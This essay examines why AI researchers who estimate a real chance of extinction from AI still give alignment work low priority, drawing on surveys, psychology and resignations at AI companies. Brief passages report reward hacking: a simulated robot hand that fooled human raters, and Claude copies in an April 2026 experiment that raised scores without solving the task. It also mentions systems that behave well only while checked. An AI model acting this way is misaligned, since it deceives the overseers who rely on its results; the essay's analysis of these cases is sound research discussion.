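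Learning from human preferences tries to solve Russell's problem by replacing a written objective with human judgment, but people may reward work that only looks successful. In one early experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be grasping the object, and the people choosing between clips rewarded it. This failure is harder to notice when machines do work that people cannot judge, and no method for that case is generally accepted.

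A pessimist can therefore say that researchers have an attack on the easy part of the problem and none on the part that could kill everyone. But that would not make the search for one worthless. Suppose she thinks that a thousand extra researchers would have only a 1% chance of finding a method, and that the method would cut the danger from 5% to 4%. Counting the 8 billion people now alive, they would prevent

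$$0.01 \times 0.01 \times \frac{8{,}000{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000} = 800$$

deaths each in expectation. This is a hundredth of what the hopeful researcher in the earlier example expected, and ten times what the gloomy one did.

The pessimist's best answer is that 1% is too generous. A thousand physicists assigned to antigravity in 1960 would not have had a 1% chance of success, since nothing in physics suggested that it was possible. Alignment is different because nothing known rules out a machine that does what people want, and researchers can already test partial methods on existing systems.

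### Whether ordinary engineering will solve the problem

Companies have a commercial reason to make AI systems do what customers want. For example, researchers concerned about safety helped to develop training with human feedback, and companies adopted it because it made chatbots more useful. An optimist can expect the same to happen with whatever methods more capable systems need.

The belief that engineers will solve the problem explains a low estimate of the danger better than it explains why someone who puts the risk at 5% would give it low priority. A respondent who holds this belief should already have allowed for it in her estimate. Her 5% then covers the cases in which ordinary engineering fails, which are the cases extra work is meant to address.

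Most respondents do not seem to think that companies' ordinary engineering will solve all the important problems. In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues defined safety research as work that reduces risk "beyond what is already accomplished" by making systems more capable, and 70% of respondents still wanted society to prioritise it more. Only 20% thought it more likely than not that users of leading systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. And 69.1% thought it likely or very likely that at least some leading systems in 2043 would often behave in ways that surprise people.

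Customers also push companies to fix only the failures that customers can see. A chatbot that refuses to answer loses business at once, but a system that behaves well only while people are checking it might still sell well.

A newer form of the belief is that AI systems will do the alignment research themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported an experiment on this in April 2026. A weak model labelled examples for a stronger one to learn from, to stand in for people supervising machines more capable than they are. The experiment measured how much of the gap between the weak model's performance and the stronger model's best performance was closed by this training. Two human researchers spent seven days on existing methods and closed 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude, working in parallel for a further five days, closed 97%.

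That is a striking result on a real research problem, but people had chosen the problem and how to score it. Some of the copies found ways to raise the score without solving the task, and people had to catch them. When Anthropic tried the best method on one of its full-size models, it gave no clear improvement.

The experiment weakens the case for recruiting another person to run well-defined alignment experiments, since machines may soon run them faster and more cheaply, but it strengthens the case for recruiting people who can design tests in which a high score really means safety. It doesn't show how much of this machine labour companies will devote to alignment, because the same systems can also speed up research that makes AI more capable. If both kinds of research become ten times faster, alignment research will not advance any faster relative to capabilities research.

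### Whether enough people already work on it

*Neglectedness* is how little effort a problem already receives. It matters because the first people to work on a problem usually take the easiest opportunities. In 2025 Stephen McAleese, who has published several counts of the field, estimated that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety and about 500 on governance and other non-technical work.

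There are many more AI researchers, though the number depends on who counts as one. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, found 165,226 different authors of papers posted in four AI-related categories of an online archive between January 2020 and February 2024. That is about 275 authors for every technical safety researcher. That ratio is too high because many of those authors were students or scientists from other fields who had used AI once. If only a tenth of them were full-time AI researchers, the ratio would still be about 27 to 1.

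Suppose that a 1% increase in a field's workforce speeds up progress by the same percentage whatever the field's size. The rest of AI has about 27 times as many people as technical safety, so one extra person would speed up safety by about 27 times the percentage. Ordinary AI research would be the better choice only if a 1% gain there were worth more than about 27 times as much as a 1% gain in safety. Someone who expects huge medical benefits from AI might believe that. Someone who thinks safety progress depends on a few exceptional people would reject the initial assumption, because most recruits would then add very little.

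McAleese's count leaves out people whose work helps with safety but isn't called safety research, such as engineers who make systems more reliable. Counting them would make the problem look less neglected. But so many respondents to the AI Impacts surveys want society to prioritise safety research more that few of them can think it has all the people it needs.

Respondents also doubted how much effort achieves elsewhere in AI. Grace and colleagues asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with only half as much of various inputs. They thought that halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have made the least difference, and that slower falls in the price of computing would have made the most. Many answered exactly 0% or 100%, which suggests that some misunderstood the question. Still, the result gives a researcher who thinks one more person would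 achieve little in alignment a reason to ask whether she achieves much more in her current work.

### Whether the remedy is political

Competition could make a good technical safety method useless. If a safe system takes an extra year to build, a company that waits may lose customers to one that does not, and a government may fear falling behind a rival country. On this view, researchers cannot reduce the danger much until laws or agreements make everyone use the methods they invent.

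Some recent evidence supports putting politics first. In the survey reported by Sandle in November 2026, more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, which suggests that many now see a need for collective decisions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions in several rounds and see one another's answers between rounds. The 272 participants considered 24 kinds of risk over the next five years and judged that the developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies were mainly responsible for dealing with them.

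The same experts had limited confidence in the measures available. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, if present trends continue. They expected pragmatic countermeasures to make the harm less severe. Even with these in place, they put the chance of catastrophe above 5% for all 24 risks, and above 10% for dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power.

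The countermeasures may work despite these figures, because a risk that ends above 10% may have started much higher. The study's catastrophes can also be far smaller than extinction, since a severe hurricane can cost $100 billion. But several of the most persistent risks, such as inequality and the concentration of power, are clearly political.

This belief fits more easily than the other three with wanting more safety research, including policy research, but not more work on Russell's problem. But most respondents in 2023 can hardly have been counting on governments to slow AI down, since slightly more of them preferred faster progress than slower progress. They may have had other kinds of regulation in mind.

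Political remedies also need technical work. The treaties that limited nuclear tests depended on seismologists who could tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. A law against releasing uncontrollable AI systems would need a test for whether a system is controllable, and nobody has a reliable one for the most capable systems. Someone who thinks the remedy is political therefore has a reason to give some alignment work higher priority, particularly work on tests that a regulator could use.

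### What people who work on these risks would do with more resources

A survey from February 2026 shows that people can think the risk is high and still give low priority to more work on part of it. The organisers of a summit for leaders in existential-risk and AI safety work surveyed people who were due to attend, and 59 agreed to share their answers publicly. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause, was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Their answers can't plausibly be put down to never having thought about the subject.

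The organisers then asked whether people working to prevent such catastrophes should put more or fewer resources into various problems, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to 2 ("much more"). The mean for takeover by a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its makers did not intend, was −0.14. This is a very slight lean towards "less". If nobody chose the extreme answers, about eight more people said "less" than "more".

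The lean towards fewer resources came from people who expected advanced AI later. The organisers divided respondents by the year they gave for a 50% chance of AI that could automate more than 90% of jobs. Those who gave 2032 or earlier leaned towards more resources for misaligned AI, and those who gave a later year leaned substantially towards fewer. These specialists' priorities were therefore related to their forecasts, whereas in the AI Impacts surveys support for safety research did not rise in step with earlier forecasts.

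Respondents most wanted to add resources to preventing *AI-enabled human takeover*, in which a person or small group uses AI that obeys them to seize lasting power. The mean was 0.78, and 43 of the 59 said "more" or "much more". They also favoured more work on making the future good if humanity survives, with a mean of 0.51. Asked to choose up to three kinds of activity for significant extra investment, they most often chose public advocacy, policy and governance, and pressure on companies. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, ranking it tenth of fourteen.

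The neglect of other problems probably explains much of this. The people at the summit belong to a community that has put much of its effort into misaligned AI for years, so they may think one more person would do more good on a problem the community has mostly ignored. The activities they chose also suggest that many see the remaining obstacles as political. Few can have thought the danger was too small to work on.

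Critics of the survey have pointed out that the organisers invited people who largely shared an outlook, and that several widely read papers that circulated before the summit argued for more attention to human takeover. The organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the papers. The question about resources was also ambiguous. Respondents could say "more" to every problem if they imagined a growing budget, but had to take from one problem to give to another if they imagined a fixed one. A score just below zero is unsurprising for the problem that already has the largest share.

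These answers give ordinary AI researchers little support for ranking alignment work below their own. The leaders were comparing work on misaligned AI with other ways to prevent a catastrophe, and deciding where their own small community should put its next recruit. Attendees broadly agreed that AI safety lacked talented people more than money, so an experienced AI researcher willing to change fields would help fill the shortage they described.

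### Harms that seem more pressing

AI researchers may also put extinction aside because they think other harms from AI deserve their attention more. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven possible developments deserved over the next thirty years. The shares answering "substantial" or "extreme" were highest for these five:

| Development | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
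| Spread of false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| Manipulation of public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| Dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations | 73% |
| Worsening economic inequality | 71% |

None of the five developments requires an AI system to escape human control. But in Portfolio's account of the 2024 round, 46% of respondents were this concerned about a powerful AI with badly set goals. Respondents rated each development separately, so they could worry about more than one.

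In the survey mentioned earlier, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked AI researchers in June and July 2024 to name their single greatest worry, then sorted the answers into categories. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse with 9.9%, misinformation with 8.8% and the effect on jobs with 7.1%. Alignment and control had 4.0%, existential risk 3.4% and human disempowerment 1.0%.

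The three categories closest to an extinction-level outcome add up to 8.4%, a little less than misinformation alone. This is an upper limit, because one answer could be counted in up to three categories. Researchers who thought artificial general intelligence inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment. About 5% of them did, compared with 1% of those who did not think it inevitable.

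AI Impacts and the University College London team have criticised each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for probabilities treats researchers as prophets and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. AI Impacts replies that the London survey had a response rate of only 4%, while O'Donovan and colleagues put it at 7.6%. The figures differ because about 7.6% of the 99,516 people invited started the survey, but the team analysed only complete answers, which came from about 4%. Either way, most of those invited did not take part, so an exact ranking of worries would be hard to defend.

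O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal" technology whose harms come from the way people use it. This fits their finding that 87% of respondents thought the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks. But a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance can still name misinformation as a concern, since it is already happening.

The concern rankings explain less about research priorities than they seem to. AI Impacts asked respondents to compare alignment work with work on "other problems in AI". Most of that other work makes systems more accurate, faster or cheaper, and has nothing to do with misinformation or inequality. Considering deepfakes more urgent than extinction gives a researcher a reason to work on detecting them, but not a reason to rank alignment below improvements in image generation, which might make deepfakes worse.

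### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that if extinction becomes a global priority, surveillance, biased decisions and the effect of AI on workers will get less attention. Their reasons are that governments can pass only so many laws, academics can study only so many problems, and people take cues from one another about what matters. They also argue that work on present harms makes extinction less likely, while a focus on extinction may get in the way of that work.

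One of their examples is open publication. A government that fears an uncontrollable AI might restrict the release of models and training data. But outside researchers need these to check for bias, and small companies need them to compete with large ones. Tim van Erven, who regretted taking the 2023 AI Impacts survey, put the complaint more harshly to Scientific American, calling vague talk of extinction a "smokescreen" for urgent present problems.

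The argument depends heavily on how likely extinction is. Richards and colleagues think it extremely unlikely. They argue that AI systems rely on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so an AI that killed everyone would soon stop working unless machines could already run the whole economy. Reaching that point would take many visible steps, and people could intervene at any of them. Richards and colleagues compare the danger to an asteroid strike, which the world spends relatively little to guard against because the chance is low.

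Someone who believes her own 5% estimate cannot use that comparison. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an asteroid or comet destroying humanity's future within a century at about one in a million. A 5% chance is 50,000 times as large, and governments already pay astronomers to look for dangerous asteroids and comets. Richards and colleagues also warn against a form of Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else, however improbable it is. But 5% is not a tiny probability, and the calculations in earlier sections used finite losses.

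Katja Grace replied to van Erven that the concerns reinforce each other, because each is a reason to be careful with AI. Richards and colleagues accept some of this. They want some research on extinction to continue, and they expect work on manipulative AI to help with both immediate and distant dangers. But they object to making extinction as high a priority as climate change or nuclear war.

In three experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the claim that extinction crowds out other concerns. They showed 10,800 participants news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Reading about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about them but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them more throughout.

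This is good evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed stock of worry. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because legislative time and research budgets are limited. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute shifted its emphasis to weapons, cyberattacks and other crime, not to extinction, but the decision shows that an official body can drop one group of harms when it concentrates on another. Experiments with headlines cannot show whether concern about extinction has had that effect on laws or research grants.

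A researcher's own time is also limited, so she can't avoid a trade-off in how she spends it. If she accepts the argument about distraction, she should spend that time addressing surveillance, manipulation, bias or another harm that Richards and colleagues list. The argument gives her no reason to continue research that addresses none of these harms.

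## The view that researchers do not act on what they believe

Many people agree that a poor family's food matters more than their own luxuries, and that the money they spend on luxuries could buy that food. Yet few of them give away everything beyond what they need. Alexander imagines them protesting that nobody does that, that it would be a lot of work, and that it would make them look weird. In 2017 he wondered how many AI researchers treat the danger of AI the same way, accepting each step of the argument and then balking at the conclusion, and said he didn't know.

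Researchers who see a real chance of extinction could reasonably give it low priority if they think it is far off, discount the future, or see little hope of preventing it. Alexander's darker reading is that some researchers have no such reason, and that their priorities conflict with their beliefs because of social and psychological factors.

The surveys are an awkward place to look for this conflict, because AI Impacts recorded opinions and not conduct. Someone who admits that giving would be better, and keeps the money, fails to act on a belief. A researcher who rates alignment work below other work, and does other work, is acting on hers. The charity comparison fits best the researchers who called alignment work *more* valuable, about 27% of respondents in 2022. If there are about 16,500 full-time AI researchers, a tenth of the authors whom O'Donovan and colleagues counted, the same share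 of them would be

$$0.27 \times 16{,}500 \approx 4{,}500$$

people. McAleese counted about 600 in technical safety. So several thousand researchers may think alignment work is more valuable than other AI work without doing it full time. The estimate is very rough, and some of these people have good reasons. A specialist in robot vision can believe that the field needs more alignment researchers and that she would make a poor one. Still, this is the group in which to look for people who resemble Alexander's reluctant donors.

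### Fear of looking unserious

A researcher who tells her department she is leaving computer vision to help prevent human extinction risks her reputation as well as her time. Her colleagues, some of whom will referee her papers, may think she takes science fiction too seriously. If fear of that reaction holds researchers back, we would expect them to express more concern in private than in public.

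Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the alignment problem, thinks reputation also shapes what researchers say about when human-level AI will arrive. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he describes a conference panel on which most of the famous speakers agreed that it was very far off. He asked the panel for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively suggested emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything and scoring 80% or 90% on a test of what pronouns refer to. He concluded that their earlier confidence had been "socially desirable verbal behavior", meant to dampen hype. But the silence is weak evidence of that, because a researcher can be confident that human-level AI is far off without knowing which easier tasks AI will still fail at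 in two years.

If researchers adjust what they say to protect their reputations, either of their survey answers could be affected. Giving alignment work a low rating can make them look hard-headed and focused on real problems. Giving a 5% chance of extinction can also help their image, because zero sounds dogmatic and 50% sounds panicky, while 5% suggests an open mind and commits them to nothing. Anyone who says that researchers privately rate the problem higher than they admit has to explain why the probabilities they report should be taken at face value.

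Colleagues do not see a respondent's questionnaire, so fear of their reaction cannot directly affect the answers. Some respondents may answer out of habit, or want the published results to make their field look sober. But fear of looking unserious is a much better explanation for a worried researcher keeping quiet around colleagues than for her ticking "less valuable" on a questionnaire.

### The smoke-filled room

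In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley described an experiment in which smoke entered a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke. Only 10% did when they sat with two actors who ignored it. When three real students sat together, someone reported the smoke in only three of eight groups (38%).

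Had each member of a group been as likely to act as a student alone, and had each decided independently, the chance of at least one report would have been

$$1 - 0.25^3 \approx 0.98$$

The usual explanation for the shortfall is *pluralistic ignorance*, in which many people privately share a worry but each thinks the others do not. Each student stays outwardly calm while checking whether the others are alarmed, so they all reassure one another.

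Yudkowsky thinks AI researchers are failing to act on signs of danger, like people who stay in a room as it fills with smoke. He points out that people readily leave a building when a fire alarm rings, even though most alarms are false and smoke under a door is better evidence of fire. He thinks the alarm works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expects no such signal for AI, because each new advance will be open to dispute, and he thinks researchers who wait until worry is respectable will act too late.

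Grace (2021) agrees that people hide fear and that this slows their response to danger, but she doubts that it stops them from acting until an alarm goes off. In one filmed rerun of the experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed put even though a fire alarm was ringing. Societies have also often acted on ambiguous evidence without a single decisive moment. Concern about the ozone layer began with a few scientists and grew until the US National Academy of Sciences backed their hypothesis in 1976. Several countries then banned the chemicals responsible.

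Evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests that people in crowds often act. Skeptoid, a podcast that examines popular beliefs, describes a study of video recordings of public conflicts in three places. At least one bystander stepped in about 90% of the time, and this was more likely when more people were present. But a street fight is much easier to recognise than a fire behind a wall, and in this respect the danger from AI is more like the fire.

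The experiment is hard to apply to the surveys for another reason. On Yudkowsky's reading, the students suspect a fire and hide their suspicion. Grace notes that Latané and Darley leaned towards a different explanation, in which calm companions stop a person from seeing the smoke as dangerous. Students who stayed in the room tended to say that it probably wasn't smoke. If calm colleagues affect AI researchers in the same way, they should lower the researchers' estimates of the danger. The field would then be full of people who answer zero, and their inaction would be consistent with their beliefs.

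Pluralistic ignorance predicts that researchers underestimate how worried their colleagues are. The best test would be to ask researchers to guess their colleagues' typical answer to the extinction question. The closest question in the 2023 survey was how far "people's concerns about future risks from AI" come from misunderstanding AI research. Grace and colleagues found that about 55% of respondents answered "almost entirely" (10.7%) or "to a large extent" (44%), while 16% answered "not much" or "hardly at all".

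In the same survey, 57.8% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. The two shares add up to about 112%, so at least roughly one respondent in eight both saw a real chance of catastrophe and attributed other people's concerns largely to misunderstanding. These respondents could be like the students in the smoke, each believing that no informed colleague shares the worry. But the question about misunderstanding did not mention extinction or specify whose concerns it meant. Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may have had the general public in mind, and a researcher can think the public fears the wrong thing while having a better-informed fear of her own.

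The public letters of 2023 allow another rough check, because the famous scientists who signed them made worry about AI more respectable than it had ever been. If embarrassment had been holding down survey answers, support for more safety research should have risen noticeably by the autumn, but it barely changed. Researchers may still have been embarrassed to voice worry at work, even if they had been answering surveys frankly all along.

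### Leaving it to somebody else

*Diffusion of responsibility* is the other common explanation for inactive bystanders. *Bystander Apathy*, a post on LessWrong, describes it as everyone hoping that someone else will go first and make the sacrifice. It can occur even when researchers are right about what their colleagues think. It also predicts the most puzzling survey result, that researchers want society to do more safety research but do not think it should displace their own kind of work.

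Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, and found all but five of them through papers submitted to NeurIPS or ICML. Many thought other people were dealing with the problem, because companies, governments or society in general would have safeguards in place before anything got out of control.

Gates also discussed with 55 of them whether they would work on alignment themselves, and 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of these wanted to learn more first, or needed a specific research question or some incentive. The others said they had different skills and priorities, would want to see examples of the problem in existing systems, or were too far from the forefront of such work. Fear of looking odd is not among these reasons, but people rarely admit it to an interviewer, so its absence proves little. Still, a researcher who wants a well-defined question before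 she changes fields seems more like Hamming's scientist, who looks for a reasonable attack on a problem, than like a student who pretends not to notice smoke.

Five or six months later, 51% of the interviewees said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Beliefs changed much more often than conduct, as we would expect from Alexander's comparison. But some of the changes in belief may have been small, or towards less worry, and so may not have called for any action. And 15% is quite a high rate for a single conversation with a stranger.

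### A danger that does not feel real

According to construal level theory in psychology, people think about near events in concrete detail and distant ones in outline. Alexander suspected an effect of this kind in the 2016 forecasts. Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel in 26 years but to take 80 years to do AI research. They knew from daily experience how hard their own job was, he suggested, and imagined the novelist's only vaguely. (They may also have been right that AI research is harder.)

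A researcher who thinks about extinction only in the abstract can estimate its probability without picturing the deaths of her own children. Yudkowsky has remarked that people who would be horrified by a plan to destroy one country can discuss the end of humanity calmly. If this abstraction keeps researchers from acting on their beliefs, a concrete description of how a catastrophe would unfold should raise the priority they give to preventing it, as well as their estimate of its likelihood.

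People also respond weakly to the size of a loss. In an American experiment in the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues told three groups that 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds were dying each year in uncovered oil ponds. The groups were willing to pay an average of $80, $78 and $88, respectively, for nets to save them. They apparently responded to the thought of a drowning bird and ignored the number. A researcher who thinks the same way may class both extinction and biased hiring software as serious harms from AI, and never ask how much worse extinction would be.

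Most of this pattern also appears in surveys of the public. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola et al., 2024) reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. Participants considered preventing extinction a priority for society and thought it deserved far more resources. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, yet participants thought the chance would have to be higher before preventing it became the top priority. AI researchers similarly express strong support for doing more safety research but little support for putting it first.

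Members of the public also combine a 5% estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI with a moderate priority for preventing it. Most of them have no AI career to protect or machine learning colleagues to impress, so the combination can arise without those pressures. It could come from thinking about the risk abstractly, or from a sensible belief that society has several urgent problems at once.

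Lay people's indifference to scale may also be partly a considered view. In a study of 2,507 people in Britain and the United States, Oxford psychologists found that most did not think extinction was uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that nearly wiped out humanity. A person-affecting view would support that judgment. But more participants called extinction uniquely bad when prompted to consider the long-term consequences, which suggests that some had not thought about those consequences.

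One survey of lay people gives a reason to doubt the researchers' numbers. In *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, 395 people gave a median of 5% for human extinction within 100 years, with a mean of 16% and a standard deviation of 23 points. All three figures almost exactly match those of the AI researchers who answered the general question in 2023. The match is partly a coincidence, because the lay people were estimating literal extinction from any cause, not just AI. Still, the distribution of the researchers' answers shows no visible effect of their expertise. That fits the suspicion that people tend to write 5% when a survey asks about the end of humanity.

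### When a career depends on the answer

*Motivated reasoning* is reasoning towards a conclusion that one wants to be true. A person whose salary, status and sense of purpose come from advancing AI has a motive to believe that advancing AI is fine.

Motivated reasoning should distort researchers' answers about the value of alignment work more than their answers about the probability of extinction, which is roughly the pattern in the surveys. The 5% estimate doesn't commit a researcher to anything unless she also believes that somebody like her could do something about the risk. But if she admits that alignment work is more valuable than her own, she comes close to admitting that she should change jobs. Yudkowsky makes a related point about researchers who say that no useful work is possible yet. He remarks that it is more comfortable not to find any, and suggests that they spend two hours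 by the clock trying to think of some.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, recalls in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he read a draft of Russell's book *Human Compatible* before 2019. He understood the argument about losing control of machines "intellectually", but had not absorbed what it meant for his own career. He was glad that some people studied AI safety, and was content to keep trying to give neural networks the ability to reason. He still felt good about his work, "somehow looking the other way" about catastrophe.

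When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Yoshua Bengio first looked for its mistakes. Over the following winter and spring, he changed his forecast for human-level AI from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He also concluded that nobody knew how to make such a system controllable. He writes that accepting this was painful because people want to see their work as good, and human nature leads them to brush the thought aside or find comfort in reassuring arguments. In TIME's *Yoshua Bengio*, he compares the experience to being told that you have been building a bomb.

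Bengio's account is the best first-hand evidence that a leading researcher could know the argument, think it deserved attention, and still leave his research unchanged for psychological reasons. But he also had ordinary reasons to wait. He thought human-level AI was very far off and would work so differently from existing systems that nobody could yet design safeguards for it. His priorities changed when his forecast did, as they would have for a researcher who had been waiting for sensible reasons. He also gave this account after changing his mind, when it would be natural to judge his earlier self harshly.

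### Assuming that things will go well

In 2023 Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, noted that about half of the researchers in the 2022 survey gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, but that almost nothing in the field's public discussion suggested this. Some researchers have confident arguments that AI will go well or is far away, but Bensinger thought most do not rely on any such argument. In his view, they start from an unspoken assumption that things will turn out fine, and see no need to change course until there is overwhelming evidence to the contrary.

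He traces part of this to two meanings of "conservative", quoting an example Yudkowsky wrote in 2001. Someone forecasting a toll bridge's income is conservative if they assume half the expected traffic, but the engineer who has to keep the bridge standing is conservative if they assume ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks. A scientist who plays down dramatic possibilities is being careful in the forecaster's sense, but is being reckless in the engineer's sense if she carries that habit into decisions about safety.

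Bengio cites a 1939 disagreement between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard. Fermi thought there was about a 10% chance that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, and considered it conservative to play this down. Szilard considered it conservative to assume that it would happen and take precautions. Three years later, Fermi oversaw the first chain reaction. People remember this story because the unlikely thing happened. If Fermi's estimates were accurate, about nine in ten of the things he gave a 10% chance did not happen. But Szilard would have been right to take precautions either way, given what a chain reaction could do.

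If Bensinger is right, researchers who put the risk at 5% and those who put it at 20% should have fairly similar priorities, because neither figure is high enough to overturn the assumption. Their priorities should change only when catastrophe starts to look likely. Coleman and colleagues' lay participants seem to reason somewhat like this, since they wanted more than a 5% chance of extinction before they would put it first.

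The assumption that things usually go well has some support, because most past predictions that a new technology would bring ruin were wrong. But a researcher's 5% estimate of the chance of extinction should already reflect that record, along with the hope that ordinary engineering will solve the problem. If she then sets the 5% aside because things usually go well, she counts the same evidence twice.

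One reader of Bensinger's essay replied that he had misdescribed the people he was criticising. The reader argued that many scientists give little weight to abstract arguments without direct evidence and do not seriously consider extinction, whatever probability they give in a survey. If so, they have no 10% belief to act on. This is again the view that the stated probabilities are unsettled, and it fits poorly with the researchers who have thought most about the subject.

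### An explanation that fits any opinion

Psychological explanations are easy to come up with, as Grace shows with her own hypothesis that shame about seeming afraid suppresses caution. She invites readers to suppose that it explains why they are relaxed about soil loss, spiders, chemicals in paint, and the idea that Democratic politicians drink children's blood. Anyone who looked into that last claim would be embarrassed to admit it, and the claim is false. So we can't tell from the presence of shame whether a danger is neglected or imaginary.

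The objection has less force against a researcher who has herself put the chance of extinction at 5%. People who ignore the story about children's blood think it has no chance of being true, whereas she is accused of neglecting a danger she considers real. That accusation could be correct even if she has greatly overestimated the danger. But anyone who accuses her still has to rule out innocent explanations. An observer can't tell whether she ranks alignment work low because she has thought hard about it and found no promising method, or because ranking it high would upset her.

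The same suspicions apply to people who work on AI safety. Their salaries and standing depend on the danger being serious. Many of their friends work in the same field, and in a group where most people put the risk of extinction at 20%, someone who says 0.1% may look naive or disloyal. Pluralistic ignorance can also work in this direction, because people who privately doubt the danger have a reason to keep quiet when everyone around them says it is serious.

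People who already believe AI is dangerous are more likely to choose to research long-term AI topics, which makes the group's agreement even less impressive. Bensinger cites an early 2021 survey of researchers on these topics at organisations including OpenAI and DeepMind. Of those who answered, 91% gave at least a 10% chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what people intended. A critic compared this to finding that most specialists in the philosophy of religion believe in God.

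Bengio accepts that his thinking is probably still biased, and asks people with strong opinions on both sides to examine the emotions behind their certainty. Yudkowsky's two hours by the clock would be a practical way to start. A researcher who thinks nothing useful can be done about alignment could use them to look for a project she would respect, and a safety researcher could write down what evidence would persuade her to return to ordinary AI research.

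## The view that one can take the risk seriously and still build AI

Evan Hubinger leads research on the alignment problem at Anthropic and was still working there on 9 September 2026, when he wrote publicly that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. TechSpot reported that he also said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

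The median answer in the 2024 AI Impacts survey was also 10%, but that question had no time limit and counted a permanent loss of human power as well as death. Hubinger's estimate is therefore considerably more alarming. He thinks the danger may be close and works on it full time, so he has little in common with respondents who rate alignment work below other AI research. The puzzle in his case is why someone so worried works for a company that builds the technology he fears.

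### Warnings from inside the companies

Hubinger was answering Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had resigned from Anthropic the day before. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the expensive first stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of data. He had moved to Anthropic earlier in 2026, partly because of its reputation for safety, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. In posts on X, he accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". His resignation post received more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

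Coxon wrote that AI developers sincerely think "it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. He said that executives and senior researchers express their fear in private but choose calmer words for the press. Samuel Marks, another senior Anthropic researcher, publicly supported him. But neither man could say how many colleagues agree, and "could" might mean a 1% chance or a 50% one. Hubinger called the risk from current models low, but he was worried about superintelligence that might arise once AI systems start improving themselves.

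Many people took Hubinger's post for a blunder or for marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. A warning that a product might kill everyone also advertises the product's power. But Coxon had given up his job, and he denied that the fear was a publicity stunt.

Palisade Research, a non-profit that broadly agrees with Coxon, then published video interviews with twelve current or former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. The Czech technology site SMARTmania describes what they said. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, a figure he considers absurdly high. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her salary.

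Palisade acknowledges that the twelve are not a representative sample. It found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and safety team members are overrepresented. It published only 12 of the 22 interviews it had recorded. The series therefore cannot show how common such estimates are among the companies' staff. It is more useful as a record of the reasons people give for staying or leaving.

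### Working on safety from the inside

Nanda said he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduces the risk. That belief is a good reason to stay only if his research achieves more inside the company than it would outside, perhaps because it needs access to the newest models. Google DeepMind also has to act on what he finds, and the safety he adds has to outweigh any help he gives the company in building more capable systems sooner.

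The last condition is hard to check. Training with human feedback, for example, made models better behaved, but it also turned chatbots into a successful product and gave companies a reason to invest more in them.

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major models, came to doubt that the company was acting on its safety work. He resigned in October 2026, saying that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough. He blamed their culture more than any particular rule. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that extinction is not one of Robinson's main worries.

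Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee on the day of Hubinger's post, although he expects humanity to permanently lose control of superintelligence if companies build it without more robust alignment. A board member can influence a company's decisions without working on its models.

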